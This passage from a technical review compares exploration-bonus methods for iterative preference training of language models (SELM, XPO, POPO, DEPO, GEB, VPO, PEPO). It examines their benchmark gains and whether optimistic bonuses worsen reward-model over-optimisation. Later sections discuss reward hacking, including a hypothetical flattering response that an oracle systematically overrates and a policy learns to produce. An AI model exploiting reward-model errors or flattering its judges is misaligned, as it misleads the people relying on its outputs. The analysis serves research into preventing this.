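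Their ablation on Mistral suggests that restricting the terms to losing responses matters. Under KL, the three GEB terms beat DPO by 1.1 to 1.4 points when the terms are averaged over all responses, and by 1.3 to 2.6 points when they are restricted to losers. Under the Hellinger distance, the difference from DPO is −0.4 to 0.7 points over all responses and 1.3 to 3.0 points with the restriction. Much of the improvement could therefore come from penalising losing responses more strongly.

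Direct measurements of exploration show small effects. In the last round, GEB policies produced more responses with a low probability under π_ref, as intended. But the share of distinct word pairs was 0.270 for DPO and between 0.269 and 0.274 for GEB. The linear version of GEB had the lowest share and the highest win rate on Mistral.

The benchmarks outside the training distribution also rank the versions differently. On AlpacaEval 2, linear GEB scored 28.3 against 25.7 for DPO, but arctanh GEB scored 24.9. Arctanh GEB had the highest win rate on the held-out UltraFeedback prompts. It also scored best on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with 71.0 against DPO's 67.6, a difference of 17 problems.

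### Results on AlpacaEval

More of these methods have been tested on AlpacaEval 2 than on any other benchmark. The scores below are length-corrected win rates after three rounds, and the DPO column gives the baseline from the same test.

| Method and starting model | DPO | With exploration term | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELM, Zephyr-7B | 22.2 | 24.3 | +2.1 |
| SELM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.2 | 34.7 | +1.5 |
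| XPO in its original test, Llama-3-8B-SFT | 27.3 | 29.4 | +2.0 |
| XPO in POPO's test, Llama-3-8B-SFT | 36.1 | 38.2 | +2.1 |
| SE-POPO, Llama-3-8B-SFT | 36.1 | 40.1 | +4.0 |
| DEPO, Llama-3-8B-SFT | 36.1 | 41.6 | +5.4 |
| GEB (three versions), Llama-3-8B-SFT | 25.7 | 24.9 to 28.3 | −0.8 to +2.6 |

Most differences are positive, but the training setup matters more. The two XPO tests started from similar models but used different prompts and oracles, and plain DPO scored 9 points higher in the later test. Scores from different tests therefore can't be compared directly.

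Zhang and colleagues report that SELM improves Zephyr by 16.2 points over the model before any preference training, but DPO alone achieves 14.2 points of that gain. Their DPO baseline is strong, because they searched for the best DPO settings and then reused them for SELM. On Llama, DPO did better after two rounds than after three, so SELM leads the best DPO model by 0.8 points, compared with 1.5 for the three-round model.

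These older results do show the pattern that exploration would produce, with gains coming mainly after the first round. The term can't affect the first round's data, and after that round SELM was level with DPO on Zephyr and 0.2 points ahead on Llama, while XPO was 1.1 points behind in its original test. In all three comparisons, the lead reached 1.5 points or more only after the third round. But the XPO experiments came with a warning that a different random seed can shift win rates by 3 to 4 points.

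Cen and colleagues report that VPO improved performance across their online and offline tests. They used the TL;DR summarisation task and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, so their results cannot be compared directly with the scores above.

### POPO and DEPO

The largest gains in the table come from two closely connected papers. Chen and colleagues compared SE-POPO with DPO and XPO, and Zhang and colleagues later added DEPO to the comparison. Their final results include:

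| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | MMLU | GPQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.22 | 7.66 | 62.61 | 32.40 | 71.77 |
| DPO | 36.14 ± 0.57 | 8.29 ± 0.34 | 63.08 ± 0.38 | 31.24 ± 0.74 | 77.38 ± 0.62 |
| XPO | 38.23 ± 0.68 | 8.21 ± 0.41 | 63.12 ± 0.62 | 31.01 ± 0.55 | 78.41 ± 0.46 |
| POPO | 40.13 ± 0.71 | 8.38 ± 0.38 | 63.18 ± 0.41 | 31.94 ± 0.63 | 77.63 ± 0.49 |
| DEPO | 41.56 ± 0.60 | 8.45 ± 0.36 | 63.23 ± 0.40 | 32.50 ± 0.46 | 78.39 ± 0.42 |

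MT-Bench scores multi-turn conversations, MMLU and GPQA test knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. The four methods barely differ except on AlpacaEval. On MMLU, the best and worst scores are 0.15 points apart. Chen and colleagues also found no clear winner on nine academic tasks. SE-POPO led on four, DPO on three and XPO on two.

The error bars probably don't measure variation between training runs. In Chen and colleagues' earlier paper, the AlpacaEval scores for DPO, XPO and POPO are 36.10, 38.23 and 40.12, all within 0.04 points of the later scores. Scores from the first two rounds match almost as closely. Independently retrained models wouldn't match this closely on so many scores if results varied by the stated 0.6 or 0.7 points. The later comparison may have reused the earlier models, and the error bars might then reflect repeated evaluation. If so, DEPO's lead of 1.4 points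 over POPO could easily be a difference between two training runs. DEPO's bonus is also unlikely to explain the lead, because it changed gradient weights by at most 2% in the earlier calculation.

The theory predicts that exploration helps most at small β, but DEPO's results give little information about whether it does. DEPO's win rates on AlpacaEval prompts were 92.3%, 92.8% and 92.1% at β = 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01. Zhang and colleagues ran DPO at only one of these values, so we can't tell whether DPO's disadvantage grows as β falls.

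### Oracles, response length and the number of rounds

Besides the public benchmarks, both papers report win rates on held-out prompts and on AlpacaEval prompts, with the training oracle as the judge. Chen and colleagues defend this choice because in real use the same population would supply the training labels and judge the result. They consider a benchmark with a different judge less informative. This is reasonable if the oracle represents people's preferences. But when the oracle is a fixed reward model, a higher win rate may only mean that the policy has learned which responses that model scores highly.

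Using a different judge doesn't settle the question either. SE-POPO's 8-billion-parameter model scored 40.1 on AlpacaEval 2, slightly above the 39.3 of Llama-3-405B-Instruct, which has about 50 times as many parameters. The smaller model is unlikely to be more capable, so AlpacaEval scores probably depend partly on style.

Length is one such element of style. In Chen and colleagues' test, the average AlpacaEval response grew from 1,182 characters in the starting model to these lengths:

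| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1,645 | 2,045 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 1,674 | 2,200 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 1,797 | 2,302 | 2,358 |

Most of this growth happens without an exploration term, but both terms add to it. Chen and colleagues explain that lowering the probability of sampled responses favours longer ones. They expect the full version of POPO's term, which uses fresh responses from the current policy, to counteract this. After the first round, SE-POPO's responses were already 9% longer than DPO's, and it led DPO by 1.9 points on AlpacaEval prompts judged by the training oracle. Better data can't explain this first-round lead, just as it can't explain COPO's. After the third round, SE-POPO's lead was 1.1 points.

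The effect on length isn't universal. In the SELM test, final responses were 1% shorter than DPO's on Zephyr and 1% longer on Llama, so length doesn't account for SELM's higher scores.

A three-round run gives an exploration term only two chances to influence the model's training data, so it can't test a regret bound that describes growth over thousands of rounds. These comparisons also hold the number of labels fixed and report final quality. They don't measure how many labels an exploration term saves, which is what the theory is mainly about.

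### Where the gains are largest

Exploration terms should help most when good responses are rare under π_ref. Li and colleagues first tested this on a problem with 1,000 possible responses, each with its own parameter, where the best response had a low initial probability. Over 5,000 rounds of 32 comparisons each, DPO concentrated on a worse response before it had sampled the best one, while all three GEB versions found the best.

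They then built a harder test from a dataset of 17,000 mathematics problems. They removed about 5,000 that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts and trained on the other 12,000. A program checked the answers, and each training pair contained one correct and one incorrect response. The scores below give the percentage of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
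|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.80 | 57.78 | 23.23 |
| GEB, linear | 92.80 | 64.59 | 28.23 |
| GEB, reciprocal | 93.00 | 65.78 | 29.48 |
| GEB, arctanh | 92.80 | 64.59 | 29.38 |

The gains of 7 to 8 points on OlympiadBench are the clearest sign that the terms help with rarely sampled answers. The program that judged the answers doesn't reward style or length, and all three versions improved by similar amounts. On AIME, which has only 30 problems, a gain of 5 to 6 points is fewer than two problems. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs for this test and compare GEB only with DPO, so the results don't show whether SELM or XPO would have done as well.

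The training problems were also less extreme than the failure cases in the theory. A problem that the model solves in 20% of attempts has a 64% chance of passing the two-attempt filter. Because every pair needed a correct response, a problem contributed no pairs until the model had solved it.

DEPO's programming test shows a different pattern, with the smallest gain on the hardest problems. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on problems from LiveCodeBench, and labelled the program that passed more test cases as the better one. DEPO beat DPO by 4.9 points on easy problems, 4.3 on medium ones and 1.0 on hard ones, while XPO beat DPO by 0.7 or 0.8 points at every level. On hard problems, the starting model solved 6.9%, DPO 8.7% and DEPO 9.7%. On medium problems, DPO raised the score from 3.8% to 14.5%, a gain more than twice as large as the further gain from DEPO.

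## Does rewarding uncertainty encourage exploitation of reward-model errors?

Favouring uncertain responses could encourage the policy to exploit reward-model errors. Training against a learned reward already steers the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates, and a bonus raises the scores of the responses on which that model is least reliable. This objection applies directly to losses such as VPO's and SELM's, which train the policy on a deliberately inflated reward.

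### Over-optimisation without a bonus

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the learned reward after the true reward has started to fall. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), optimising a fixed reward model almost always raises its scores, but true performance improves only at first and then often declines. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made this measurable in 2023 by replacing the human labellers with a large "gold" reward model and training a smaller proxy on its labels. Researchers can then score every response with both models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the same decline appears in best-of-n sampling, which just picks the highest-scoring of n responses.

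Over-optimisation can occur even when the reward model's errors average zero. Suppose each estimated reward is the true reward plus an independent error, and the errors are normally distributed across the reference policy's responses with mean zero and standard deviation s. The KL-penalised policy weights each response by exp(estimated reward/β), which favours responses with positive errors and raises the average error from 0 to s²/β. At β = 0.1, the policy's average true reward is 0.1 below its average estimated reward when s = 0.1, and 0.9 below when s = 0.3.

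This weighting also favours uncertain responses as a group. For example, many familiar responses might have s = 0.1 and many unfamiliar ones s = 0.3, with the same true rewards in both groups. At β = 0.1, training on the estimates alone multiplies the odds of producing an unfamiliar response by e⁴, or about 55, because that group contains more large positive errors. Adding a bonus of two standard deviations multiplies the odds by e⁴ again, for a total factor of about 3,000. Subtracting two standard deviations instead exactly cancels the first factor of e⁴.

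*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, makes the general point that a reward model can be accurate on average over the observed comparisons and still cause large regret, because optimisation concentrates on responses that the model overrates.

### Why the sign depends on new labels

An identity from Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, shows when a bonus is safe. Let r̂ be the reward the learner trains on, including any bonus or penalty, and let π̂ be the best policy for r̂. Then for any other policy π,

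J(π) − J(π̂) = E_π[r⋆ − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r⋆] − β · KL(π ‖ π̂).

The shortfall therefore depends on how much the learner underrates π's responses and how much it overrates its own. A valid bonus prevents the learner from underrating π's responses, so any shortfall must come from overrating its own. An online learner submits those responses for comparison, and the labels correct the overestimate, whereas a learner with a fixed dataset gets no new labels to correct it.

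An offline learner should therefore subtract the uncertainty. This rules out overrating, so the learner can fall short of π only by underrating π's responses. Xiong and colleagues prove that this shortfall is at most twice the confidence width times the average coverage term of π's responses, measured relative to a baseline. So the pessimistic learner does nearly as well as any policy that the dataset covers well, even if the dataset covers other responses poorly.

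In the earlier example, A's estimated reward was 0.6 ± 0.05 and B's was 0.4 ± 0.4. The optimistic policy picks B, while the pessimistic one picks A because its lowest plausible reward is 0.55, compared with 0 for B. If B's true reward is 0.3 and no more labels arrive, the optimistic policy gets at least 0.25 less reward per answer than it would by picking A.

VPO switches between the two approaches by changing one sign. It minimises L(r) − αJ⋆(r) online and L(r) + αJ⋆(r) offline. In the earlier two-response example, where the reference policy produces B with probability 0.1, the offline version stays at the reference policy until it has data. If B then wins n comparisons in a row, setting the derivative of the offline loss to zero gives, for small β,

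π(B) ≈ 0.1 + n/(2α),

until this reaches 1. With α = 100, the policy produces B about 30% of the time after 40 wins and 60% after 100. Plain DPO has α = 0, so enough training on a single win moves nearly all the probability to B.

Cen and colleagues tested the offline version of VPO on ARC-Challenge, using fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers. DPO's accuracy dropped significantly after 1,000 iterations and kept falling, while VPO's held steady. This supports using the minus sign with fixed data, but the experiment did not test whether new labels make the plus sign safe.

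### When labels arrive too late

Optimism corrects an overestimate only if the learner gets labels for the overrated responses. No labels are collected after the last update, so a final policy trained with an optimistic loss can favour responses that nobody has labelled. Regret bounds and XPO's guarantee for its best policy don't specifically cover this final policy. This gap matters a great deal in a run with only three rounds.

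Over-optimisation can also happen between rounds of data collection. Xiong and colleagues note that the developers of Claude and Llama 2 typically collected new comparisons about once a week. Until the next batch arrives, the policy trains against the same reward model, with no new comparisons to correct its errors.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measures how well repeated labelling corrects these errors when there is no exploration bonus. In each of four rounds, a 410-million-parameter policy produced pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs, and a 70-million-parameter proxy learned from the labels. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so the policy could move very far from its starting point.

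In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 and eventually became negative. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold reward even at high divergences. The gap between proxy and gold rewards had also narrowed. Training the proxy on all comparisons so far worked better than using only the newest ones. But the gains diminished after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

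These results support the claim that fresh labels correct a reward model, but a better reward model doesn't always repair the policy. When each round continued from the previous policy instead of restarting, performance collapsed in the second round, and the average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of entropy, meaning the policy's responses had become too uniform. Optimistic learners in theory avoid this because they find the exact best policy for each new reward, however bad the previous policy was. An optimistic language model that continues from its last checkpoint may not recover from a bad policy so easily.

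### Errors that more labels cannot remove

The argument for optimism also depends on the preference oracle being right on average. Suppose the reference policy produces a flattering kind of response once in a million samples. It has the same true reward as ordinary responses, but the oracle consistently rates it 2 higher. At β = 0.1, the best policy for the oracle's reward produces it 99.8% of the time. True reward doesn't change, so the KL penalty lowers the true objective by about 1.4.

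A passive learner that makes 10,000 comparisons has a 2% chance of sampling this response at least once. An optimistic learner looks for it, and the oracle then prefers it in 88% of comparisons with ordinary responses. As the labels accumulate, the bonus shrinks, but the learner becomes more confident in the wrong answer. Optimism therefore helps the learner find rare errors in the oracle as well as rare good responses. Subtracting epistemic uncertainty doesn't help after the labels are collected, because the learner is no longer uncertain about what the oracle prefers.

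Experiments can't detect this problem when the same model supplies the labels and judges the result. Asghari and colleagues used one simulator for both, and also to help choose hyperparameters, so exploiting a systematic error in it would look like an improvement.

Even with a perfect oracle, the learner can also fail if its class of reward functions doesn't contain the true reward. Suppose a short, a medium and a long response have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 0.2, but the learner assumes that reward is linear in length. A sloping line is highest at one end, so the learner never ranks the medium response first, however many comparisons it makes. The elliptical bonus still shrinks towards zero because a single weight is easy to estimate.

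Both of VPO's guarantees assume a linear reward, and XPO's assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy. Neural networks are much more flexible than linear models, but the gold-model experiments use a proxy much smaller than the gold model to reflect the view that human preferences are too complex for any finite network to represent. Some of the over-optimisation that remained after Wolf and colleagues' fourth round may occur because the proxy can't fully represent the gold model, in which case more rounds wouldn't remove it.

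### Keeping the bonus out of the final policy

Developers can explore with one policy and keep another. Xiong and colleagues use a main policy, π₁, which is the best policy for the maximum-likelihood reward with no bonus. A second policy, π₂, which they call the enhancer, supplies the other response in each comparison. The enhancer's own shortfall doesn't count, so it can explore freely.

The enhancer maximises Γ(π), the confidence width times the coverage term of the average feature difference between π's responses and the main policy's. It may choose only policies that satisfy β · KL(π ‖ π₁) ≤ Γ(π). The earlier identity explains this constraint:

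1. The main policy's shortfall against the optimal policy π⋆ equals the error in the estimated reward difference between them, minus β · KL(π⋆ ‖ π₁).
2. With high probability, that error is at most Γ(π⋆). The shortfall can't be negative, so β · KL(π⋆ ‖ π₁) is also at most Γ(π⋆), and π⋆ satisfies the constraint.
3. The enhancer picks the most uncertain policy allowed, so Γ(π₂) is at least Γ(π⋆). The main policy's shortfall is therefore at most Γ(π₂).

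Comparing responses from the two policies reduces this uncertainty, so the main policy improves without training on an inflated reward. The ideal enhancer is difficult to compute for a language model, so Xiong and colleagues use variants of the main policy instead. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) keeps the same division of roles, and *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) extends it to preferences that don't come from a reward function.

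Asghari and colleagues' exploration algorithm also keeps uncertainty out of the policy's reward, using it only to choose which responses to label. In both designs, the final policy can still over-optimise the reward estimate, which isn't adjusted for uncertainty. One could also subtract uncertainty from the reward when training the final policy. This would add little complexity, since *RewardUQ* computes both upper and lower reward bounds from the same uncertainty estimate.

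Developers can also select the final policy from checkpoints saved during training. Asghari and colleagues do this for their offline baseline, saving every 160th version and keeping the one with the highest win rate on 1,000 separate prompts. Hoeffding's inequality applies directly because the test prompts are not used to train the checkpoints. With 10 checkpoints and 1,000 comparisons each, all ten measured win rates are within 5.5 percentage points of their true values with probability 95%. This bound requires no assumption about the reward class, but any systematic error in the judge still affects the choice.

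Validation loss on stored preference pairs is a poor substitute for win rates. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) found that stopping DPO at its lowest validation loss selected a suboptimal checkpoint.

### Recent evidence for subtracting uncertainty

Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, makes DPO pessimistic by splitting a fixed dataset into L parts and training a separate policy on each. After putting the policies on a common scale, it gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability any policy assigns it. Suppose two policies give one response probabilities of 0.60 and 0.02, and another response 0.30 and 0.25. Averaging slightly favours the first response, but PEPO makes the second more than ten times as likely as the first.

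They trained on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against each starting model on AlpacaEval 2. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell sharply on all the models they tested. PEPO's rose and levelled off when L was large enough. The table compares PEPO with two other methods designed to prevent over-optimisation, each at its best epoch:

| Model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
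|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

The error margins in Barla and colleagues' results appear to measure variation between prompts, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ.

PEPO's guarantee doesn't explain these results. It covers only finite lists of prompts and responses, and even one prompt with 10 responses requires 27 ensemble members at δ = 0.05, while the experiments used two or three. With that few members, the penalty is mild: if errors are normally distributed, the minimum is on average only 0.6 or 0.8 standard deviations below the mean. Adding more members made the 7-billion-parameter models worse, because each member then trained on less data.

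Other work supports subtracting an uncertainty term, with some qualifications. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the covariance of the supervised model's responses to derive a penalty with the same form as the elliptical bonus but the opposite sign, and offers this as an explanation for why its regulariser limits reward hacking. Wolf and colleagues tried training on the lowest score from the reward models of successive rounds. This did worse than training one reward model on all the comparisons when the reward models had 70 million parameters, but came close by the fourth round when they had 160 million. When new labels are available, collecting and keeping them may therefore matter more than penalising uncertainty.

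### Over-optimisation under optimistic training

No published experiment appears to have tracked both proxy and gold rewards during training with an optimistic bonus. The studies of over-optimisation described here use no bonus, and the studies of exploration mostly report final win rates.

Cen and colleagues' online experiments come closest to testing this. On the TL;DR summarisation task, VPO's win rate fluctuated more during training than online DPO's, and the fluctuations shrank when they reduced the weight α from 0.1 to 0.01. They suggest as an explanation that more varied data may delay learning. The same pattern could arise if the policy repeatedly moved towards overrated responses and new labels then corrected it. VPO still finished ahead of online DPO, and the larger α did better in direct comparisons, so any such mistakes did no lasting harm in that test.

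The revised version of their paper adds a test on AlpacaEval 2, starting from Zephyr-7B. VPO's length-corrected scores over three rounds were 22.5, 21.8 and 22.2, compared with 20.5, 22.1 and 22.2 for DPO. VPO's scores didn't collapse, but its lead over DPO was gone by the second round. A direct test would repeat Wolf and colleagues' gold-model experiment with and without an exploration term, and score the final policy with a second gold model that supplied none of the labels.
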